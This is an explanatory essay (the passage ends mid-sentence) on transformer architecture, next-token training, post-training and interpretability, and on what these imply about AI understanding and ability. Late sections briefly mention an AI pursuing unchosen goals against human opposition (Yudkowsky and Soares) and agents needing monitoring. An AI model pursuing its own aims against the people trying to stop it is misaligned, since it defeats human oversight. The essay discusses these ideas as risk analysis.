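# How understanding transformer architecture bears on judgements of AI capability and risk

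## How a transformer works and how it is trained

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Nearly all large language models use the transformer, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. Nearly all also begin their training with the same task, predicting the next piece of a text. People have concluded from these two facts that the models cannot reason, that they must make errors, that they cannot be dangerous, or that humans can supervise them by reading what they write. Whether any of these conclusions follows depends on details that this short description leaves out.

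Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues built the transformer to translate between languages (*Attention Is All You Need*, 2017). The recurrent networks that then dominated the field processed a sentence one position at a time, so they could not start on the fiftieth word until they had finished the forty-ninth. A transformer processes all positions of a given text in parallel, which suits hardware that does many calculations at once. The team's larger model trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors and beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by more than 2 points on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

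### Tokens and embeddings

A neural network works on numbers, so text must first be converted into them. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The developer starts with single bytes (the units in which computers store characters), finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats. For example, "t" and "h" merge into "th", and then "th" and "e" merge into "the". The merging stops when the vocabulary reaches the planned size. By then, common words are single tokens and rare words take several.

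Developers choose a model's vocabulary, and that choice affects how text is split into tokens. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with a vocabulary of 163,840 tokens for five languages. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on another Korean model, reports that its tokenizer averages 5.40 bytes per token on general Korean text, compared with 4.36 for the tokenizer of the Chinese model Qwen3.5. The same Korean text therefore takes about 24 percent more tokens with Qwen3.5.

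Each token has a number in the vocabulary. The network first looks that number up in a table to get the token's embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that stands for the token from then on. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a current family of fully open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives the largest model's vocabulary as 250,624 tokens and the length of each vector as 6,144 entries, so the table holds about 1.5 billion numbers. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network's weights, as its adjustable numbers are called.

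### Attention

The table returns the same vector for "bank" in "river bank" and in "bank loan". Attention is the operation that brings the surrounding text in. The network multiplies each token's current vector by three matrices of weights and gets three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more of that other token's value goes into the first token's result. Vaswani and colleagues wrote the whole operation in one line:

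Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the number of entries in a key. QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

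As an example, we can compute the row for "sat" in the text "The cat sat", using d = 4 and made-up numbers. The query of "sat" is (2, 0, 1, 0).

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (10, 0) |
| cat | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0, 10) |
| sat | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (10, 10) |

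The result for "sat" is the weighted sum of the values, 0.09 × (10, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 10) + 0.24 × (10, 10) = (3.3, 9.1). Two thirds of the weight falls on "cat". In a trained model, a weight like that might link a verb to its subject, but the formula contains no rule about verbs or subjects. Training sets the matrices that produce the queries and keys, and these matrices determine which tokens match.

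Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a workable range. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so longer vectors produce more widely scattered scores. Softmax then puts almost all the attention on one token, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that training would stall because small changes to the model's parameters would hardly alter the output. Even in the toy example, leaving out the division raises the share of "cat" from 0.67 to 0.87.

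Models that generate text add a mask, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, so that those tokens get a weight of zero. The row for "cat" can then draw on "The" and "cat" but not on "sat". Without the mask, a model in training could copy the token it has to predict.

A layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The 2017 model had eight heads, each working on vectors of 64 entries. The network joined their outputs into a vector of 512 entries, the model's full width, and multiplied it by one more matrix. Because a single head can produce only one average over the text, using several lets the layer draw on different tokens for different purposes.

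### Layers, and the probabilities at the end

Attention moves information between tokens. The step after it, the feed-forward network, works on each token's vector separately, with the same weights at every position:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

In the 2017 model, the first matrix expands the vector from 512 entries to 2,048, the max sets every negative entry to zero, and the second matrix reduces the vector to 512 entries again. Without the max, the two matrix multiplications would be equivalent to a single one, and the second matrix would add nothing.

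One round of attention and feed-forward makes a layer. The network adds the output of each step to the vector that went in, so a layer modifies a token's vector rather than replacing it. A normalisation step keeps the numbers from growing or shrinking too much as they pass through. All layers have the same form but different weights, and each layer after the first works on vectors that already carry context gathered by earlier layers.

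After the last layer, the network multiplies the final token's vector by one more matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities. For the input "The cat sat on the", the flagship K2-Horizon model produces 250,624 probabilities, nearly all close to zero. This run from input to probabilities is called a forward pass. It goes through the same number of layers whether the next token is easy or hard to predict. Theorists have used this fixed depth to derive formal limits on what one pass can compute.

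### What current models have kept and changed

The original transformer had an encoder that took in the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation. Models that only continue text use just the decoder. Otherwise the outline above still describes them, and their components have changed more than the overall design.

| | Vaswani and colleagues, base model | *K2-Horizon*, largest model |
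|---|---|---|
| Layers | 6 in each half | 61 |
| Entries per token vector | 512 | 6,144 |
| Attention heads | 8 | 48 for queries, 8 for keys and values |
| Feed-forward part of a layer | one network | 192 selectable networks, 8 active per token, plus one always active (except in the first three layers) |
| Vocabulary | about 37,000 (English–German) | 250,624 |
| Training text | 4.5 million sentence pairs (English–German) | 15.1 trillion tokens in pre-training |

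The row on feed-forward networks describes a mixture of experts, in which a small router picks 8 of the 192 networks for each token. A model with some 375 billion weights therefore uses only about 23 billion of them on any one token. The uneven head count also reduces the resources the model needs. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) describes grouped-query attention, in which a group of query heads shares one key matrix and one value matrix. Attention by itself does not take word order into account, because a weighted sum is the same whatever the order of its terms. In 2017 the designers added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each embedding to mark its position. Most current models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the match between two tokens varies with the distance between them.

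Attention has also begun to change, mainly to reduce the computation and memory that long texts require. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, surveyed 59 documented releases from 14 model families. None of the 6 from 2022 and 2023 mixed different kinds of attention or memory, but 9 of the 25 from 2024 and 2025 did, as did 17 of the 27 from 2026 that they could classify. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a leading Chinese open model, describes layers that compress every 4 tokens into one key-value entry and others that do the same for every 128. Some designs replace most attention layers with layers that summarise earlier tokens in a running state of fixed size, much as the old recurrent networks did. Qwen3.8-27B has three such layers for each layer of full attention.

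All eleven high-performing open models that Tan and colleagues compared still have some way for a token to draw directly on individual earlier tokens or compressed blocks of them. They picked the sample by hand, and it covers only what developers publish, which is much less for the strongest closed models. It is safe to say that nearly all large language models are transformers, but a proof about the exact attention of the 2017 transformer does not automatically apply to a model in which three out of four layers do something else.

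### Generating text

A forward pass produces probabilities for the next token. In autoregressive generation, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the input, and runs the network again on the longer input, repeating until it picks a token that marks the end. The weights stay fixed throughout. Programs usually store the keys and values of earlier tokens to save time, but this adds no information because the network could recompute them from the text so far.

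Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the samples that someone sees. The rule for picking a token is a setting outside the network. Greedy selection always takes the most probable token. Top-p sampling draws only from the most probable tokens that together reach a chosen share of the total probability, say 90 percent. Temperature divides all the scores by a constant before the softmax. If "mat" has a probability of 50 percent, "sofa" 30 and "floor" 20, a temperature of 0.5 raises "mat" to 66 percent and lowers "floor" to 11. The same weights can therefore produce predictable or erratic prose, and what someone notices about a chatbot's style may be due to its sampling settings.

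### Pre-training on the next token

Before training, the weights are random and so are the network's guesses. Pre-training changes the weights so that the tokens that come next in actual text get higher probabilities. The developers run a stretch of text through the network and record, at each position, the probability the network gave to the token that did follow. The loss for one prediction is the negative logarithm of that probability, and the objective is to make the average loss over all N predictions as small as possible. This average is the cross-entropy:

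L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token t | all tokens before t)

If the network gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. If it gave 0.01, the loss is −ln 0.01 = 4.61. The loss is zero only when the probability is 1, and it grows without limit as the probability nears zero. Where a text could continue in several ways, the network minimises its average loss by giving each continuation a probability equal to the share of cases in which it occurs.

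The correction to the weights is calculated with calculus, starting from the scores at the output. The correct token's score is pushed up by one minus its probability, and each other token's score is pushed down by its own probability. The upward push is 0.5 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. An algorithm called backpropagation carries these pushes back through the layers and calculates how each weight should change. Because a later token uses the keys and values of earlier ones, the correction also reaches the computation at those earlier positions. Training can therefore change what the network computes at a given word to improve a prediction several thousand tokens later, even though the target at each position in the "next-token objective" is only the next token.

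The mask makes training efficient because the model makes a prediction at every position in a text in the same pass. The largest K2-Horizon model trained for 450,000 steps, with about 33.5 million tokens in each. *K2-Horizon* reports an average loss of 0.98 over the last 1,000 steps. Assuming the usual natural-log units, that corresponds to a typical probability of about 38 percent on the correct token, out of a quarter of a million candidates.

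Real training recipes differ from the textbook version. The K2-Horizon team's pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pre-training, so its models were only partly trained to predict what people wrote. *DeepSeek-V4* describes adding a module that predicts one token further ahead, with its loss weighted at 0.3 for most of the training. It also describes rearranging some documents so that the model has to fill in a missing middle from the text on both sides.

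### Post-training

After pre-training, a model continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or may produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers usually begin to change this behaviour with supervised fine-tuning. They collect requests with good answers and train the model on the answers, using the same cross-entropy loss as in pre-training.

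Reinforcement learning changes the training objective. The model writes a complete answer, a procedure scores it, and the training algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable and those of low-scoring answers less probable. The objective is to maximise the expected score, E[r(x, y)], where x is a request and y is an answer sampled from the model. Developers obtain the score r in two main ways.

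In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. They cannot read the millions of answers that training produces, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a numerical score that predicts the raters' preferences. For tasks where a program can check the result, the score can come from running code against tests or comparing the final figure with the known solution. DeepSeek uses a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization for this. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and two succeed. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below. The algorithm rescales these differences and uses them to make every token in a right attempt more likely and every token in a wrong one less likely.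 In the simplest version, the program checks only the outcome, so training reinforces whatever steps led to a right answer, including steps that no person would have taken.

The two kinds of score are becoming less distinct. For tasks that a simple program cannot check, the DeepSeek-V4 developers dropped the separate reward model and had the model itself judge answers against written criteria, using only a small set of human annotations. For their largest model, the K2-Horizon developers trained five specialist models, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (including when to abstain). Each specialist acted in a test environment while a verifier scored the outcome. The developers then merged the five sets of weights into one.

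During pre-training, the correct token at each position is the one in the document, and training rewards the model only for predicting it. Reinforcement learning has no reference document. An answer gets the full score if it passes the tests, even if nobody has written it before, and imitating a typical human answer doesn't help if that answer is wrong. After post-training, the model still outputs a probability for each possible next token, but the probabilities now reflect both what tends to follow in documents and what got a high score.

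Both recipes return to text-matching at the end, so training doesn't divide cleanly into two phases. The K2-Horizon team finished with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, which took 8.6 days, against 4.7 for reinforcement learning. Pre-training used far more computing than either. The DeepSeek-V4 developers trained one final model, on text it was writing, to match the next-token probabilities of more than ten specialist models that had already been trained using scores. Lin points out that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so the behaviour they add can't be stripped away to reveal an unchanged model underneath.

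### Tools and agents

A model that only emits tokens can still act if another program carries out what the tokens specify. The DeepSeek-V4 developers trained their model to write requests in a fixed format that names a tool and its parameters. The surrounding software detects a request, runs the search or command, and appends the result to the text, which becomes input for the next forward pass. Software that repeats this cycle until a task is finished is an agent. According to Lin, this loop can serve as a controller that makes decisions, although each call to the model is still next-token prediction.

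### Four things that "how it works" can mean

Someone who argues "I know how these models work, so they cannot do this" may be reasoning from the architecture, the training objective, the algorithm in the trained weights, or the deployed system. People understand some of these much better than others, and many disputes over what language models can do depend on which one the argument started from.

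The architecture is the arithmetic of the forward pass, including the attention formula, the feed-forward networks and the number of layers. Its designers specify it completely, and anyone can read the code for an open model such as K2-Horizon. The architecture determines what the network could compute given suitable weights (its expressivity), but does not by itself determine which weights training will find.

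Designers also specify the training objective exactly, since they write down the loss and the scoring rules, but this does not tell them why training goes as it does. The DeepSeek-V4 developers found two techniques that stop sudden jumps in the loss, but wrote that a full theoretical account of them "remains an open question". The objective also does not determine how a network meets it. A model that gives "42" a high probability after "17 + 25 =" may have memorized that line or may carry out the addition, and the loss for that prediction is the same either way.

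That difference lies in the algorithm, the procedure that the trained weights carry out. The largest K2-Horizon model consists of about 379 billion numbers, all public, but reading them does not reveal this procedure. Engineers find out what parts of a network do by experimenting after training. Vaswani and colleagues inspected their finished model and saw that different heads performed different tasks that nobody had assigned, some apparently related to sentence structure. DuoAttention, a later method that Tan and colleagues describe, has to run an optimisation to discover which heads of a finished model need the distant text and which can manage with recent tokens. Engineers can then run some heads on less memory, but they learn little about what the heads do with the text they retrieve. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews mechanistic interpretability, a research field that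 tries to recover these procedures. The field has explained some behaviours of some models, but no one has a full account of any large one.

The deployed system is the product people use, which combines the model with sampling settings, standing instructions, tools, filters and stored memory. The company that runs it knows these components and can change them overnight without changing the model's weights. For instance, DeepSeek-V4 offers three levels of reasoning effort, and the highest adds a standing instruction to be as thorough as possible. Outsiders often see only some of these components, and the system's behaviour also depends on the websites, files and people it interacts with. Lin found that a scientific publisher, the Association for Psychological Science, treated the training objective as if it described the whole system. Its rules warn authors that language models can produce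 content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin does not dispute this, but he objects that the wording encourages readers to see the models as mere text generators, when what a product delivers also depends on its prompts, its access to sources, and whether anyone checked the result against those sources.

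## The argument that a model which only predicts the next word cannot understand

A popular argument about language models has four steps. Developers train a model only to predict text. Surface statistics, meaning facts about which words tend to appear near which others, are enough for that task. So the model learns only those statistics and nothing about what the words refer to, which means it doesn't understand them. Without understanding, it will never manage some tasks. Some people conclude only that the model lacks understanding, some add that its abilities are limited, and some also conclude that a mere word predictor can't be dangerous.

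### The octopus and the parrot

The linguists Bender and Koller (2020) give the most exact version of the argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define the form of language as whatever we can observe of it, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to evoke. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns a window in the world that speaker and listener share. A training text contains only the e of each pair, so they conclude that a system that learns from text alone cannot learn M, however much text it gets.

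Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages over an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Eventually O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, O replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often responded that way to similar wording. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. O cannot connect the words "bear" and "sticks" to anything, so it cannot help. Bender and Koller gave the same emergency as a prompt to GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, and it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

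This version of the argument depends on word patterns, however well learned, never connecting a word with a thing. It doesn't depend on prediction being easy, since O predicts very well. Bender and Koller could also point to experiments on the models of the time. In 2019, Niven and Kao had found that BERT, a language model from Google, did surprisingly well on a test of judging arguments. When they added negated copies of the test examples, so that particular words no longer gave the answers away, BERT's score fell to chance.

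The widely used term "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), where "stochastic" means governed by probabilities. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how those forms combined in its training data. On this account, no communicative intent lies behind the output, and no model of the world or of the reader's mind. Readers supply the meaning themselves, because people automatically look for a speaker's intent when they meet a language they speak. Researchers can test whether a network contains a model of the world, unlike much else in this dispute.

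By 2025 the argument had reached general magazines. That June, Tyler Austin Harper wrote in *The Atlantic* that language models write "by making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". The blog post *AI and the man behind the curtain* quotes this line and calls such descriptions oversimplified but close to the heart of the matter. Harper also wrote that the models "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything, a line Kelsey Piper quotes in a rebuttal, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026).

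Lisikh argues in *The AI reasoning myth* that larger models only mimic better and "cannot deduce because their architecture doesn't implement logical inference". The attention formula implements neither logical inference nor English grammar, yet the models write grammatical English. A rule that is absent from the architecture may therefore still be present in the trained weights.

### A milder case against human terms

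*A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* (2025), a post by halvar.flake on the blog ADD / XOR / ROL, objects to human words for language models without claiming that the models are weak. It treats each token as a point in n-dimensional space and a text as a path through that space. The model and its sampling program together are a function from (Rⁿ)ᶜ to (Rⁿ)ᶜ that takes the last c points and moves the path on by one, where c is the longest text the model can take in. He finds asking whether such a function has values or might wake up as odd as asking this about a weather simulation.

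He would restate safety in the same terms. A model gives any particular text s a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(s) = Π p(token t | all tokens before t)

The risk in one run is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that nobody wants. Nobody can compute that sum, because there are too many possible texts (about 10⁵⁴⁰ of only 100 tokens, with a vocabulary the size of K2-Horizon's) and people can describe the unwanted ones only by giving examples. halvar.flake thinks work on this problem would go better without talk of behaviours, ethics and goals.

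*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) gives him some support. It analyses hundreds of thousands of research articles and finds that human terms for models are common and spreading. Such terms can bring in assumptions that narrow the research, for instance that a model must reason in natural language. Goedecke, in *Why we should anthropomorphize LLMs*, accepts that a model is a function from texts to texts and that brains are far more complex, but still defends using human terms.

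Describing a model as a function does not imply a limit on its abilities, since the rule that assigns the best move to every chess position is also a function. halvar.flake does not claim there is such a limit, and he expects the number of problems that models can solve to keep growing.

### What it takes to predict text

Surface statistics are enough for some predictions, such as "Christmas" after "Merry". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the risks of advanced AI, argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it. His example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote the line "2021, 43, 47" only had to choose two primes and multiply them. A model works from left to right, so it has to predict "43" from "2021" alone, and to do that well it has to factor the number.

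We can measure the difference by treating each number as one token. The smaller factor of 2,021 cannot exceed its square root, which is just under 45, so it must be one of 14 primes. A model that has learned only this might give each prime a probability of 1/14, for a loss of ln 14 = 2.64. A model that can factor gets a loss near zero. With primes of several hundred digits, a computer can still write the line in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way to predict it.

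Ordinary text has the same property in a weaker form. The results section of a scientific paper reports findings that even the scientists may not have expected. An author may spend days on an essay, while the model has one forward pass to predict each token. Predicting which mistake someone will make can take more skill than making it. The training objective therefore keeps rewarding improvement beyond the level of the people who wrote the text.

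*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of a transcript in which a physics professor thinks about a student's question and then answers. A model that could predict the professor's answers without having seen them before would have to reason about physics at least as well as the professor does.

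The conclusion follows for a model that predicts that well, but an actual model may fall far short. One reply to Yudkowsky describes a game of rock, paper, scissors in which a player is shown the opponent's move in advance, but strongly encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption. A player who wins a third of the games has shown only an ability to guess, however hard the game is in principle. Yudkowsky grants that GPT models won't factor large numbers. His argument refutes the claim that prediction requires only surface statistics, but it doesn't establish how much more any real model has learned.

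### What researchers have found inside models

Today in Tabs' *A.I. Isn't People* claims that humanity understands language models "perfectly well", because the programmer Andrej Karpathy wrote a working one in 200 lines of Python. Those lines specify the architecture and the training procedure, but not the algorithm in the trained weights, which researchers have to find by experiment.

An early experiment used Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves such as "F5" and "D6". The lists didn't describe the board or the rules, yet the model learned to continue them with legal moves almost every time. Li's team then trained probes, small separate networks that predict a fact from a model's internal vectors. The probes could determine whether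 each square held a black disc, a white disc or no disc.

A probe may pick up information that the model never uses. To rule this out, the team altered the vectors so that the probe read a square as the other colour, and the model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. So a network trained only to predict the next symbol contained a record of the board and used it to make its predictions. Othello is an easy case because the moves completely determine the board, and text seldom fixes the state of the world so fully.

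*Building the science of predictive systems for AI safety* (Shai, 2024) reports a more general result. Some sequences of symbols depend on something hidden, as the clothes people wear depend on weather that an observer indoors can't see. The best predictor of such a sequence keeps a probability for each possible hidden state and revises these probabilities with every new symbol. Shai and his collaborators worked out from theory what geometric pattern these sets of probabilities should form, then found that pattern in the vectors of transformers trained on next-token prediction, even when it was an intricate fractal. The vectors also carried information about the entire future of the sequence, although training had scored only the next token.

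Anthropic, which makes Claude, looks for such structures in its commercial models. In 2025 its researchers studied how Claude completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". They looked at features, which are patterns in a model's internal vectors that researchers have matched with concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before Claude began the second line. Claude then wrote a line that led up to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

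The economist Scott Cunningham wrongly took this to mean that Claude does not generate text one token at a time. Each forward pass still yields one token, but the vectors at an earlier position can represent a word that will appear much later. Training can produce this because it corrects the computation at earlier positions too. Brad DeLong, another economist, quotes Cunningham in *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, & Co* (2025) and replies that language models are much too simple for words like "planning". He may be right about the word, but the model had represented a candidate rhyme before it began the line, and that rhyme affected how the line came out.

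Anthropic's team also examined how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, describes the result in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). A line break is a token, so predicting one is next-token prediction. Claude's network keeps track of how many characters the current line has and compares this with the length at which lines usually end, whereas a table of frequencies would record how often a break follows each word.

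Alexander explains Claude's way of representing the count as a compromise. If each possible count had its own dimension, a document with 100 characters to a line would use 100 dimensions for this small task. A single dimension, with a larger value for a larger count, would take less space, but the network can't handle values that finely. Claude instead uses six dimensions, in which the possible counts lie along a coiled curve like a helix, and it compares two counts by rotating such curves. Training on prediction produced this procedure, including its intermediate quantities, though counting characters is hardly an understanding of the world.

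Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) argue in *Reify This* that interpretability research mistakenly treats statistical artifacts as concrete things, an error they call reification. The criticism has some force, because researchers choose the categories they look for. Li's team found that simple probes did badly at telling black discs from white in the Othello model. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, later found that simple probes worked well when they classified discs as "mine" or "the opponent's" instead. Interventions guard against reification better than labels do, because altering an accidental pattern would be unlikely to change the output as researchers predicted. So far, researchers have done such experiments on only a few behaviours. The results refute the claim that training on prediction never yields more than surface statistics, but they don't show how much of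 an ordinary chatbot answer depends on anything more.

### What post-training changes

Piper rejects the premise that current chatbots are simply next-token predictors. For comparison, she installed the original GPT-2, which has had no post-training, on her laptop. When she typed "who was the president in 1880", GPT-2 continued the sentence with an invented clause about "the first president ever to resign under fire". When she added "answer in iambic pentameter", it produced a passage about a Mrs. Taylor and a letter from 1881. Today's chatbots answer such requests because developers have trained them to follow instructions. The comparison exaggerates the effect of this training because GPT-2 is also, as she admits, a very weak predictor by current standards.

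One of Piper's readers replied that language models are next-token predictors at every stage. He argued that fine-tuning shifts the probabilities, but that almost all the information is in the model beforehand. He is right that the model still outputs next-token probabilities, but after reinforcement learning they also reflect which answers scored well. *If Anyone Builds It* calls this added quality "steering". A model may have learned that a dirty joke most likely ends in a swear word and still produce a different punchline because training discouraged swearing.

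Piper also notes that a chatbot will write improbable text on request, and asks how a machine that predicts likely tokens could do that. This point is weaker, because strange text is a likely response to a request for strange text.

Post-training matters a great deal to Bender and Koller's argument because they limited the argument to systems "trained only on the task of string prediction". Their thought experiment about Java shows why. A model trains on all the well-formed Java code published on GitHub, but never on what any program does when it runs. They take the meaning of a program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs, so the code alone leaves the meaning out. Developers now supply some of what is missing when they reward a model for writing programs that pass tests. Many models also train on images, and Piper's copy of Claude read an error message from a screenshot. The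 octopus had no comparable access to coconuts. Training provides less of this access on most subjects other than code, since a human rating of two answers conveys little about what a coconut is.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026) that humans are "active seekers of information, not passive predictors of next tokens". Her contrast fits pre-training, where developers choose the text in advance, but it fits AI agents less well because their own searches and commands determine part of what they read next.

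### Alexander on levels

Alexander thinks the argument would fail even for a model without any post-training, because it confuses what a system was optimised for with what the system does internally. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about either, and a monk whose brain evolved for reproduction can choose celibacy.

Alexander finds a closer parallel in predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting itself when it is wrong. A child learns addition partly because only addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Alexander compares humans and language models at four levels.

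| Level | Humans | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What designed the learner | Evolution, through survival and reproduction | AI companies, for profit |
| How it learns | By predicting the next sensory input | By predicting the next token |
| What it has learned | Knowledge of the world, and steps such as carrying the one | "Probably" a model of the world as well |
| How the material carries this out | Doughnut-shaped patterns in brain cells that track location | Helices that count characters |

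The comparison with evolution shows a gap in the argument, because what a training process selects for is different from the procedure the trained model uses. *Against LLM reductionism* concedes that language models are pattern matching in a sense, since they probably have many attention heads and neurons that detect patterns. But we can't infer from this what those components compute together. The training objective is still worth knowing because we can use it to predict some kinds of error.

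Alexander has less support for likening people to models at every level. He presents predictive coding as increasingly accepted in neuroscience rather than settled, and calls its match with next-token prediction close but inexact. His "probably" in the third row is fair, because a study of line breaks can't show that a model does mathematics the way people do.

Many readers who replied on Astral Codex Ten agreed with Alexander. One objected that prediction leaves out motive, because people also evaluate what they are about to say and have reasons for saying it. Another said that language models have no "object model", an internal picture of things and how they behave, whereas brain scans reveal one in humans. Others answered that a scan shows only where blood flows when someone pictures a hammer, while researchers can alter a language model's internal features to make it bring up a chosen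 topic. Another reader argued only that calling a language model "just a next token predictor" does not help anyone decide whether it is intelligent, and Alexander's analogy supports that much.

### Understanding, ability and danger

Whether language models understand depends on what "understand" means. If it means keeping and using an internal record of the situation a text describes, then the Othello model understands one small world, and Bender, Gebru and colleagues were wrong to rule out any model of the world. If it means working out what a speaker intends, as Bender and Koller define it, the experiments don't settle whether models understand, because a board position in a network's vectors is not a communicative intent. Someone who holds this definition can accept every finding from inside the models without conceding that the models understand.

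Consciousness is a separate question. *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word* (Toohey, 2026) summarises the science fiction author's case against chatbot consciousness. Chiang argues that a model can write a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan without bringing either to life, and that the helpful chatbot is just as fictional a character. Even if Chiang is right, that character's answers can be correct.

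The claim that such a model's ability has a ceiling has held up worst. Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Current chatbots have had other training too, so their success would not refute this prediction, but it does count against Harper and Lisikh, who wrote about the chatbots people use. Piper asked Claude to find and install GPT-2, which took less than five minutes. In another tab, Claude was modifying a video game, and when the game crashed, Claude found the cause and fixed it. The reader who disputed her account of training asked a Claude model to add a major feature to a program, but the bugs took so long to find that he saved no time and may have lost some. Because results vary this much, ability should be measured task by task, and benchmark results are better evidence of its limits than the training objective is.

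Some people still think the question of understanding bears on jobs. In *A Response To Critics Of My AI Article*, Jesse Singal reports an exchange with the writer Osita Nwanevu, who wrote that to ask whether a model can think is also to ask whether it can be a doctor or only a doctor's tool. Singal answers that the economic effects depend mainly on whether the model does the tasks competently, whatever happens "under the hood". Nwanevu's distinction matters for who should be responsible for a diagnosis, but a hospital can check whether a model's diagnoses are correct without first deciding whether it thinks.

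Bender, Gebru and colleagues, the best-known proponents of the argument, derived several dangers from the lack of understanding itself. People take fluent text to be meaningful, so they trust it too readily, absorb the stereotypes in it, or use it to mislead others. As an example, they cited a study of extremism in which GPT-3 answered questions about the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary force, with a fluent and detailed career history of its leader. halvar.flake, who rejects all talk of a model's mind, finds it unsurprising that an AI agent needs monitoring. He writes that it is a random sequence generator with access to a computer's command line, so "literally anything can happen". Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, also reject the picture of large models as intelligent agents. They compare them with writing, print and internet search,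 which changed societies without understanding anything.

Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a different danger, that training will give AI systems aims nobody chose. The findings about rhymes and line breaks hardly bear on this, because they show only that a network can prepare a word some way ahead, which is far from pursuing a goal for days against opposition. But a lack of understanding wouldn't rule out the danger. A chess program understands nothing in Bender and Koller's sense, and it still beats people who are trying their best to stop it.

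## Errors forecast from the training setup: unlikely answers, letter counts and invented facts

The training objective sets no clear limit on a model's ability, but researchers have used it, along with the way models process text, to explain why models make mistakes on answers with improbable wording, miscount letters, and invent facts such as a stranger's birthday.

### Improbable answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) borrowed a method from biology and cognitive science: explaining a system by the problem that shaped it. For example, the mammalian spine evolved for walking on four legs, which helps explain why people get back pain. Language models are trained to predict internet text, and the team expected traces of this training (the "embers") to remain even when someone uses a model for arithmetic or for decoding a cipher.

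Their reasoning starts from Bayes' rule. A model that looks for the most probable output, given an input, faces the same problem as one that maximises this product:

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well an output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is in text. A cipher has one correct decoding, so a perfect decoder would set the first factor to zero for every other answer, and the second would make no difference. A trained network estimates the first factor imperfectly, so some wrong answers keep a share of the probability, and the more common ones have an advantage. The team predicted that models would do worse when the right answer is an unlikely string of words, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter. They claimed only that a network's mistakes should look as if it computed the two factors separately, not that it actually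 does so.

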